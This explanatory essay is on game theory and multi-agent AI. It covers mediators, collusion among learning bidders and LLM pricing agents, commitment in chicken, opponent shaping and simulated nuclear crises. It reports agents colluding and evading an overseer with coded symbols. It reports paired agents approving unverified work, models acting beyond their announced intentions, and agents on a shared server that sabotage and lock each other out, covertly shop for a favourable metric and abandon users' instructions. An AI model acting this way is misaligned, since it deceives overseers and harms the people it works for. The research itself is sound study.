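Critics can fairly object that the theory assumes away much of the problem by taking the mediator in these examples for granted. The mediator has to know the payoffs, for instance. If each driver gets 5 instead of 6 when both swerve, the rule that was best before no longer works, because a driver told to swerve would expect 4 by obeying and 4.67 by going straight. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies a moderator who knows which actions the players can take but not how they value the outcomes, and who has to make recommendations and watch how the players respond.

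The players must also believe that others will follow the mediator's advice. Duffy and Feltovich note that ignoring the mediator is always an equilibrium too. If A expects B to disregard the advice, A has no reason to follow it, and the drivers are left playing the original game. An auction's payment rule doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to bidders whether or not they trust it. Software agents may start following a mediator sooner than people do. In simulations in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), learning agents followed one after their first few updates, but their interests hardly conflicted in that game.

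In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) offered a more ambitious defence that needs no mediator. He proved that if all players are rational and start from the same beliefs about how the world might be, so that they disagree only because they have seen different things, their play must form a correlated equilibrium. Anything the players have observed, including their upbringing and experience, can serve as the signal. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the shared starting beliefs themselves need explaining. Players might acquire them through long experience with one another, or from a mediator who publicly announces the probabilities, but either explanation relies on a history or an institution that Aumann's argument had left out.

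Conversation can sometimes take the mediator's place. Moreno and Wooders (1998) let players talk before a three-player version of matching pennies, and the players coordinated their choices in a way that Nash equilibrium could not explain. But two of the three had identical interests, so they had every reason to be honest with each other. Drivers in chicken have less reason to be honest, because each wants to convince the other that it will go straight.

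## The case that self-interested bidders learn to collude

The guarantees for first-price auctions cover only total welfare, so they can hold even when bidders keep their bids low together at the seller's expense. Many economists who study pricing software expect learning bidders to do this. They think agents told only to maximise their own profit will often learn to bid low, or to charge high prices if they are selling.

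Agents can end up bidding low in several ways. If they can exchange messages, they may simply agree to do so. Without messages, they may rely on reward and punishment, where each keeps its bid low because a higher one would set off a bidding war. They may also have failed to learn that outbidding the other is profitable, in which case the low bids are a learning error that benefits both. Some economists count only agreement or punishment as collusion, but the seller receives the same low price in every case.

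### Sellers that learned to charge more

Much of the debate started with sellers competing on price, which is a first-price auction in reverse. The buyer takes the lowest offer instead of the highest bid, so cutting a price is like raising a bid.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs kept track of past prices, so they could learn to respond to a rival's last move. After long training, they captured about 70 per cent or more of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. They also learned something like punishment, in that when one cut its price, the other cut too, and prices then rose over several rounds until they were high again.

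In a column about their study, republished by Naked Capitalism, Calvano and colleagues describe how sceptics responded to earlier simulations of this kind. The sceptics argued that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs may just have failed to learn the competitive equilibrium, in which case the problem should fade as AI improves. The punishments are evidence against this explanation for sellers that remember past prices, but later work on auctions used bidders with no such memory.

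### A million auctions between two Q-learners

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders who always value the item at 1. Each chooses among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and a tie is equally likely to go to either bidder. A bidder stores only an estimate of each bid's payoff, which it updates with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99. It doesn't record the rival's last bid, so it cannot learn a rule such as "bid high after the other bids high". The estimates all start too high, which leads the bidder to try every bid early on, and it then bids at random less and less often.

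Bidders like these should compete away almost all their profit. If they tie at a bid of $b$, each earns $(1-b)/2$ on average. Bidding one step more wins for certain and earns $0.95-b$, which is better whenever $b$ is below 0.90. In equilibrium, both bid 0.95. (The rule of bidding half one's value applied to rivals whose values were uncertain. Here they are fixed and equal.)

In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the second-price bidders ended at 0.95, while the first-price bidders ended at a wide range of bids that averaged 0.24. Each first-price bidder therefore earned about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 for each second-price bidder, and the seller received three-quarters less revenue than in the second-price auctions.

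Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the first-price bidders had got stuck at low bids because their random trials died out. They ran 100 million auctions in which bidders kept making one choice in a thousand at random. The bids still stayed low most of the time, although they kept moving among several low levels.

### Why low bids come back

Suppose both bidders offer 0.30, so each earns 0.35 on average. Eventually bidder A tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches to that bid. Bidder B now loses at 0.30, so its estimate for that bid falls and it starts trying others. The search pauses when both land on the same bid, perhaps 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, less than when both bid 0.30. A's estimate for 0.30 still reflects that better period, so A eventually goes back to it. If B tries a low bid at about the same time, they tie at 0.30 again, and the cycle can restart.

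The payment rule matters because a first-price winner pays its own bid, so it wants to win by as little as possible. If one bidder drops from 0.95, the other gains by lowering its bid to one step above the rival's new bid. A second-price winner pays the rival's bid regardless of its own, so it has no reason to follow the rival down. In second-price auctions, bids therefore rise as the bidders experiment, without any pressure to fall again.

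Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this account against other explanations. One was that the second-price auction might be easier to learn because it has a dominant strategy. But when they made the winner pay a mixture of the two bids, which removes the dominant strategy, bidders still always reached competitive bids as long as the mixture was close to the second-price rule. Another was that profitable deviations are harder to find in a first-price auction. From a tie at 0.35, only bids up to about 0.65 are an improvement, whereas any higher bid is an improvement under the second-price rule. Restricting trials to neighbouring bids removed that difference and barely changed the results. When bidders in both formats started at a low bid of 0.40, the second-price bidders climbed back to competitive bids, while the first-price bidders stayed low. Adding an artificial tendency to explore low bids made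 bidders in both formats settle below the equilibrium. This fits the idea that a downward pull causes the low bids, though the artificial rule only roughly imitates the pull in a real first-price auction.

The standard theory of cartels, in which bidders keep bids low by threatening retaliation, explains the simulations poorly. Suppose both bidders offer 0.05 and would return to 0.95 forever if either deviated. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, this is an equilibrium of the repeated first-price auction if the discount factor is at least 0.49, and of the second-price auction if it is at least 0.51. Taking turns to win requires 0.63 in the first-price auction but only 0.03 in the second-price one, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay 0.05, which leaves the other almost nothing to gain by cheating. If threats sustained the collusion, second-price auctions should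 be at least about as easy to rig as first-price ones. In the simulations they were harder to rig, and the bidders have no memory of past bids on which to base a threat.

That makes learning error the better description, but the error persisted even after a hundred million auctions. A bidder tied at 0.30 could earn 0.30 more per auction by raising its bid one step, so two no-regret learners could not stay there. The Q-learners repeatedly find the better bid, but each time the rival's reaction wipes out the gain.

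More competition reduced collusion somewhat. With three bidders, collusion was harder to sustain at the same discount factor, but it returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the factor to 0.999. When they added a random outside bid to each auction, the two learners mostly ended up bidding 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been best for them. By contrast, *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) found that simulated markets in which the lowest price wins were generally resilient to tacit coordination that nobody had engineered.

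### Telling bidders what would have won

In 2019, Google moved its Ad Manager auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price. It also began telling buyers, after each auction, the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their first-price bidders the same information and let them use it to update all 19 estimates after every auction, including those for bids they had not made.

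The change breaks the cycle by stopping bidders from returning to a lower bid. Suppose they have moved from 0.30 to 0.35. Bidder A can now work out that 0.30 would have lost the latest auction, so its estimate of what 0.30 earns falls quickly instead of relying on old results. A can also see that 0.40 would have won for certain and earned 0.60, compared with an average of 0.325 from the tie. Bids therefore climb, and in 500 runs they settled near 0.90. At that level, outbidding by one step earns 0.05 for certain, the same as the average from a tie, so bidders gain nothing by going higher.

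The information in effect supplies the hindsight comparison that ordinary Q-learning lacks, but it works only if the bidding software uses it this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders who remember recent bids could also use it to monitor each other, so revealing it could make collusion easier.

Disclosure also had the opposite effect in simulations of generalized second-price auctions, which sell the advertising positions beside search results. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues found that revenue from Q-learning bidders was substantially higher when the bidders had less detailed information about rival bids. This doesn't contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz's result, because the auction format was different and the bidders differed from one another, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz used an identical pair. Together, the two results suggest that a seller should not expect more disclosure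 to raise bids in every auction.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Q-learners need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them once deployed, so a company might never let one set its prices. Language models avoid much of this problem because they come already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. GPT-4 was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

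Two agents acted as competing sellers, each paying 1 per unit. At the competitive price of 1.47, each would earn 22.3 per round. A monopolist controlling both sellers would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 per round from each. Every round, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans and insights for its next turn, and chose a price. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was a program.

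Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each one 21 times for 300 rounds. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The first also included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second included encouragement to explore in risky or aggressive ways and a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, about 55 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit.

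The 2026 version of the paper repeats the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway to monopoly profit. GPT-5.2 still charged high prices, although the sceptics' argument would predict that a much more capable model would learn not to.

The agents' written plans give some idea of why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and the first prompt produced most of them. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small, but they show that the plans influence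 the price.

Fish and colleagues also told agents that early profit is better than late profit, which should weaken the threat of a future price war. The average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. With the first prompt, a seller's price fell on average by about a tenth of the amount by which its rival had undercut it in the previous round. With the second prompt, it fell by about a fiftieth. Under the market's demand formula, responses this small would do little to deter price cuts. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns about 32.7. A seller that cut its price to 1.60 and kept it there would earn about 36.3 at first. Based on the first prompt's averages, the rival would eventually lower its price by about 0.04, and the price-cutter would still earn 34.7. The averages may understate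 how strongly an agent would react to a sudden large cut. Taken at face value, they suggest that the agents avoided price wars even though their rivals would have retaliated only weakly.

Fish and colleagues also ran first-price auctions with GPT-4 bidders, who all had the same value for the item in every round. In one prompt, they reminded the bidders that lower bids mean higher profits when they win, and in the other, that higher bids are more likely to win. With the first prompt, each bidder earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, which implies a winning price of around 77 per cent of the value. With the second, each earned 0.6 per cent and bid about the full value.

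This effect is much milder than the one among Q-learners, whose bids averaged 0.24, and one sentence in the prompt removed it. The sentence that produced low bids nearly recommended them, so the bidders might have shaded because of that advice, without any expectation about how the rival would react. Still, the software told them the minimum winning bid after every round, and this information, which restored competition among Q-learners, did not stop them from bidding low.

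### More bidders, less patience

In a Dutch auction, the price starts at a level that suits the auctioneer and moves until somebody accepts it, so each bidder only has to decide how long to wait. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) studied language models that bid in repeated Dutch auctions and could not communicate. The bidders were accepting payouts from a platform, so successful collusion meant high prices.

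Prices rose above the competitive level in small auctions and returned to it as the number of bidders grew. Some models coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, in line with the theoretical incentives. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* concludes that changing the structure of the market can work better than limiting the models' capabilities.

A simple calculation shows why numbers should matter if punishment holds the group together. Suppose $n$ bidders share a total profit of $\pi$ per round, and any one of them could take all of it once, after which competition would leave nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, staying in the group is worthwhile if

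$$\frac{\pi}{n(1-\gamma)}\ge\pi,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma\ge1-\frac1n$$

Two bidders need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, five need 0.8, and ten need 0.9. Finding less collusion in larger groups would not by itself rule out learning error, since a larger group is also less likely to choose the same bid at the same time by chance.

### Collusion by agreement

Agreements are easy to find when models can talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, and five buyers valued each lot at $100, so the competitive price was $90. GPT-4.1 played all ten roles for 30 rounds, with instructions to maximise its company's profit. In half the sessions, the sellers could send one another a message each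 round.

When sellers could message each other, they asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. But messaging did not raise the sellers' total profit, which averaged $451 with messages and $613 without. The difference may be chance, because profit without messages varied widely between sessions. Buyers could wait for lower prices, and sellers earned nothing from offers that no buyer accepted.

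Agrawal and colleagues also added a message in which the chief executive threatened to decommission the agent if margins were not healthy. The average trade price rose from about $90.50 to $96. An overseer who watched for collusion lowered it to $86, but had almost no effect when combined with the chief executive's message. After the overseer caught the sellers colluding and limited them to five characters per message, some kept signalling with arrows and other symbols. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure may simply have made each seller reluctant to lower its price, without any coordination.

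*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar agreements among thirteen models from several developers. Three sellers and three buyers traded for eight rounds with an optional chat channel, and the prompts did not suggest what to use it for. In many games, the sellers set minimum prices or took turns to make the most profitable sale. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the game logs for anti-competitive conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. The scores do not measure how far prices rose. Preventing sellers from talking to each other did not end this conduct, because some then made private deals with individual buyers.

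Newer agents seem to need even less encouragement to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

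Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The first plainly is, but the second is harder to judge without knowing how far prices were above cost, because identical sellers in a highly competitive market would also charge identical prices. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of a model tend to act alike in similar situations, so they can match each other without a plan. Acting alike does not always help the agents, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which reduced their rewards.

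### When the reason to collude disappears

If collusion depends on the profit it brings, it should stop when the profit stops. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this outside a market. Two agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after reading the complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but the channel between the agents carried only 200 at a time, so an agent that followed the rule would always reject. The reward usually favoured approval. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved anyway, and saved each pair's history once they had done so twice.

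Cahyono then told the agents that the rewards had stopped. Pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents still approved each other's work in 56 per cent of later episodes, pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents in 100 per cent, and pairs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents in 97 per cent. When he erased both agents' memories, the figure fell to zero for all three models. When he erased only one agent's memory, that agent always refused to approve unverified work, but its partner still approved it in 56 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the pair often went back to colluding.

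Collusion between Q-learners is more fragile in that it collapses when a new rival arrives, because each learner has adapted to the particular rival it trained with. A language model can apply a general conclusion from its history, for example that a summary is good enough, when dealing with a new partner.

The agents in this experiment bent a rule they could not satisfy, which is quite different from fixing a price. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and a double auction with GPT-6 Luna, but neither gave a usable test because agents with no shared history had no competitive behaviour to return to. He therefore could not tell whether collusion had persisted or the agents were continuing as before.

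Experiments with human bidders provide closer evidence. Li and Plott (2009), in *Tacit collusion in auctions and conditions for its facilitation and prevention*, designed laboratory auctions with rising prices in which people quickly learned to collude without an agreement. Once established, the collusion was highly resistant to rule changes that weakened it as an equilibrium.

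## The case that self-interested agents clash over who must yield

When bidders collude, they gain what the seller loses, and the item still goes to someone who wants it. A crash in chicken hurts both drivers and benefits nobody. Some researchers see this kind of waste as the main danger when self-interested agents meet. Each agent earns most when the other yields, so each has a reason to refuse. If both refuse, they crash, although either would have done better by yielding.

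### Commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked who backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a single-lane road. Each driver would rather back up than stay stuck, and each knows the other would too, so the situation alone doesn't determine who will yield. Schelling argued that a bargainer can win by giving up the freedom to retreat.

He gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

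In the chicken matrix used here, if one driver visibly disables the steering wheel, the other gets 2 for swerving or 0 for crashing. The other driver therefore swerves, and the committed driver gets 7. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that players with conflicting interests may ignore what the other says and crash, but a credible commitment by one makes swerving the other's best reply. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out how much the ability to commit matters.

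The tactic fails when both sides use it. Schelling imagines a culture in which a certain oath makes any offer final. If the parties meet in person, the first to swear the oath wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, binding them to incompatible positions and preventing a sale.

Drivers who must decide simultaneously whether to commit face the same problem. Suppose that if neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium and each average a payoff of 4.67.

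| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| **A commits** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs rank in the same order as in the original game, so the race to commit is itself a game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver commits in 7 of 13 meetings. They crash in about 31 per cent of meetings, compared with 11 per cent when commitment is impossible, and each driver's average payoff is only 3.23. Being able to commit helps a driver when the other can't, but here it leaves both worse off.

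*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the general form of this problem, a commitment game, in which agents choose commitments before actions. It also discusses conditional commitments, which can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each driver could promise to swerve if the other makes the same promise, and to go straight otherwise. Both would then get 6, while a driver who refused to promise would get at most 2. But agents would have to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

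Schelling also saw that a bargainer can commit by sending an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, as long as the other side knows this. A bargainer who can't receive messages may even gain, because the other side's commitment then can't deter their own. A program with fixed instructions and no incoming channel would have both advantages, but if two such programs played chicken and neither was set to yield, they would crash. Real commitments are often weaker. The seller of the house, for example, could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

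### What a worse crash changes

Higher stakes might seem to make conflict more dangerous, but for players who randomise they do the opposite. Let a crash pay $-K$ instead of 0. By the same reasoning as before, each driver in the mixed equilibrium swerves with probability

$$q=\frac{K+2}{K+3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{chance of a crash}=(1-q)^2=\frac{1}{(K+3)^2}$$

The drivers crash once in 100 meetings when $K=7$ and once in 10,000 when $K=97$. Crashes become rarer so quickly that the average loss from them, $K/(K+3)^2$, also falls as $K$ rises above 3.

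This only works for drivers who are still deciding. Suppose one driver in a hundred has already committed to going straight and nobody can tell which. While $K$ is below 97, the other drivers compensate by going straight less often, and the formula still holds for the population as a whole. At $K=97$ they have stopped going straight altogether. If $K$ rises further, two committed drivers still meet once in 10,000 meetings, so the average loss grows in proportion to $K$. When $K$ is one million, each driver loses an average of 100 points per meeting in a game where the best possible payoff is 7.

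When one driver visibly commits to going straight, a worse crash gives the other driver more reason to swerve. The danger comes from commitments the other driver doesn't know about or learns about too late.

### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

An agent can commit itself without a contract or a broken steering wheel. It can learn to be stubborn because stubbornness changes what its opponent learns.

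A simple learner adjusts its behaviour in whatever direction would increase its payoff if the opponent's behaviour stayed fixed. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which drops that assumption. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the numbers that determine how agents A and B play, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ their average payoffs. A simple learner adjusts $\theta_A$ to increase $V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B)$. A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

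$$V_A\big(\theta_A,\;\theta_B+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B(\theta_A,\theta_B)\big)$$

The added term is A's forecast of B's next learning step, and $\eta$ sets how large a step A expects. Because the forecast depends on $\theta_A$, A can gain by changing what B learns next.

In the chicken matrix, if A goes straight with probability $x$, B gains $1-3x$ on average by going straight instead of swerving. At the mixed equilibrium $x$ is $1/3$, so B does equally well either way. If A raises $x$ to $1/2$, B averages half a point less by going straight than by swerving, so B starts learning to swerve, which benefits A. A simple learner at the mixed equilibrium has no reason to raise $x$, but a LOLA learner does. If B is also a LOLA learner, both may start going straight more often at the same time, each expecting the other to back down.

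Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested self-interested learners in chicken. They earned 30 each if both swerved and lost 30 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. The agents were transparent, meaning each could predict the other's choice before making its own. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, each had to choose without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. Hutter trained each pair for 1,000 steps and repeated this 100 times.

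When two simple learners played chicken, one learned to go straight every time and the other learned to swerve, so they did not end up crashing and the average payoff was 20. Small differences at the start determined which learner did which. This counts against the idea that learning alone produces conflict.

Opponent-aware learners could influence who yielded. A LOLA learner with $\eta=3$ averaged 33 against one with $\eta=1$, which averaged about 10. With a related method, stable opponent shaping, the learner with $\eta=1$ got 0 against one with $\eta=3$. The winner had learned to go straight regardless of what it predicted, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But expecting too large a step was a disadvantage, and LOLA learners with $\eta=10$ lost almost every time to those with $\eta=1$ or $\eta=3$.

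Two opponent-aware learners sometimes learned to crash, but only when Hutter used simplified formulas with a large $\eta$. Each kept going straight because it wrongly predicted that the other would start swerving. The original LOLA work also used a simplified formula, so the failure is not artificial. With the exact formula, crashing never became the typical outcome, and for some intermediate values of $\eta$ two LOLA learners were most likely to both swerve.

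Hutter also asked which learner an owner should choose if the owner receives the payoff from one final game. In his prisoner's dilemma, simple learners always defected and earned 10 each. LOLA learners with $\eta=3$ did about as well as possible against every opponent he tried, and two of them earned nearly 30 each by cooperating. Selfish owners would therefore choose learners that cooperate. In chicken, $\eta=3$ was again the best choice, but two such learners averaged about 21, which is statistically no better than the 20 from simple learners. Both owners in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to the mutual defection of simple learners, but in chicken each owner still wants the other's agent to yield, and choosing a cleverer learner doesn't resolve that conflict.

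Language models can also learn this kind of influence. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 20-round games of chicken. When both copies were simple learners that updated after every game, each training run settled into one of the two pure equilibria. The researchers then made one copy a "shaper", which updated only after five games and whose prompt included a running count of past outcomes. This count gave it information about how its rival's play changed during learning. The shaper learned to steer the rival into yielding. These core experiments paired a shaper with a simple learner, so they don't show whether two shapers would crash.

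### Pedestrians and automated cars

The same problem arises in traffic. An automated car that stops whenever somebody steps in front of it has in effect committed to yielding, the reverse of the commitment Schelling described. Pedestrians learn that they can always go first, and on a busy street the car may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

In 2018 Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a model called sequential chicken for such encounters. The 2020 survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* describes early laboratory studies in which pedestrians played the game and researchers fitted the model to their choices. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) report the first test with a real automated vehicle.

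In the model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point along lines of squares. Each turn, both simultaneously choose to advance one square or two. The model measures every payoff in seconds, so the penalty for a collision is the amount of time a player would give up to avoid one. Working backwards from the possible endings gives the equilibrium. As the two get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down, with the probability per turn rising towards one half. Once only one slows down, the conflict is over and the other goes first. But there is always some chance, possibly tiny, that neither slows down, and without that threat the pedestrian would have no reason to let the car pass.

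Soni and Fox had 27 people each cross in front of a small automated car 20 times. The car set its speed using the equilibrium strategy, assuming a collision penalty of 100 seconds. For safety, it could travel at only 0.2 metres per second, so the pedestrians had to take small steps to match its speed. A person in the car could stop it at any time. Pedestrians yielded more often as they approached the crossing point, closely following the model until the last metre. They won 57 per cent of the contested encounters, but the experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so this share is weak evidence of who would win on a real road.

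The collision penalty that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was only three seconds, although one would expect people to value avoiding a real collision at millions of seconds. The participants knew that the person in the car would prevent any harm. That person had to make an emergency stop three times, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the safety control and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Soni and Fox suggest that the small penalty may partly reflect discomfort at a vehicle coming too close. If so, a car could discourage people from stepping out by coming uncomfortably near them, without a real risk of hitting anyone.

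This experiment's design is the closest to chicken of the settings described here, but its safety measures removed the possibility of a crash. It also had no car that always yielded, so it doesn't measure how much a car gains by sometimes refusing to yield. Soni and Fox rely on earlier work for the claim that pedestrians exploit cautious cars.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to a game of chicken. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions were ranked from complete surrender to strategic nuclear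 war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

The models often reasoned as Schelling would have expected. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 per cent of Claude's games, 71 per cent of Gemini's and 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Gemini also described its own unpredictability as a strategic asset. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

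The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases at the lower levels of the ladder, but at the highest levels, in 60 per cent of cases, it went further than it had announced. Going further than announced cannot deter an opponent, because a commitment works only if the other side knows about it beforehand.

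Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent backed off on the next turn in only 27 per cent of cases. A game between two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Credibility therefore did not determine whether the sides fought, since each side could believe either that the other would attack or that it would hold back.

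GPT-5.2's restraint had the same drawback as the cautious car's. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against the other models, which had learned they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won six of eight matches. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down, and GPT-5.2 defeated it shortly afterward.

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne's paper gives the same percentage for games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level.

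These results are weaker evidence about chicken than they appear, because the scoring rewards escalation. After each turn, territory moves towards the side that chose the higher step, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. In chicken, the best reply to an opponent who won't yield is to yield, but here a side that yields to an escalating opponent loses territory, so matching or exceeding the opponent's step is usually better. Escalation wears down both sides' forces, but the only mutual disaster in the rules is for both to choose strategic nuclear war on the same turn. All 21 games had a winner, so by the simulation's scoring none ended in mutual disaster. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

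The rules also reward nuclear use, because threats of strategic attack have their full effect on territory only after one side has used a nuclear weapon. The prompts encouraged escalation too. In one scenario, the models were warned that backing down would look weak and that the state would lose its allies. In another, they were warned that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The lack of concessions may therefore be due to these instructions as much as to any reluctance by the models to yield.

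It is also unclear how far a model's behavior in a game carries over to other settings. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine it tested took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

### Three agents on one server

In an experiment from August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of a model an ordinary programming job with conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, but in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic observed the agents for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

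All the models soon assumed the others were blocking them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all of them agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

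Mythos 5 agents reached truces, but in some runs one agent first shut out the others and later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. Agents often reached a truce after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked a human to decide.

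The conflict resembles chicken because each agent could finish its task only if the others yielded, and continued fighting could leave the server useless to all. Mythos Preview, a related model, noted this risk while considering whether to lock the others out. But an agent that acted quickly enough could defeat the others, as in a fight between unequal animals, while two drivers who both go straight in chicken always crash. The agents could also talk, undo what they had done and appeal to a human, which players cannot do in a single round of chicken.

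It is also unclear whether the agents were self-interested in the sense used here. Anthropic gave them tasks rather than payoffs. An agent that cared only about finishing its own task would have little reason to accept a truce that left the task undone, unless it expected to lose anyway. The high share of truces may therefore mean that Mythos 5 gave weight to something besides its instructions. If so, we can learn little from it about how strictly self-interested agents would settle the same dispute.

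In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents created their own version of a signal that decides who yields. They held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program and agreed to accept the result. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program, abandoning their own users' instructions.

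## Whether learning bidders reach competitive bids

Researchers who trust auction rules and researchers who expect collusion disagree first about what bids learning agents end up making. When Banchio and Skrzypacz had two Q-learners bid for an item that each valued at 1, the bids averaged 0.24, although equilibrium bids in that auction are 0.90 or 0.95. Agents using other learning rules reach the equilibrium in the same auction. The disagreement is therefore about which learners reach the equilibrium bid, and with what information about past auctions.

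### What no regret leaves open

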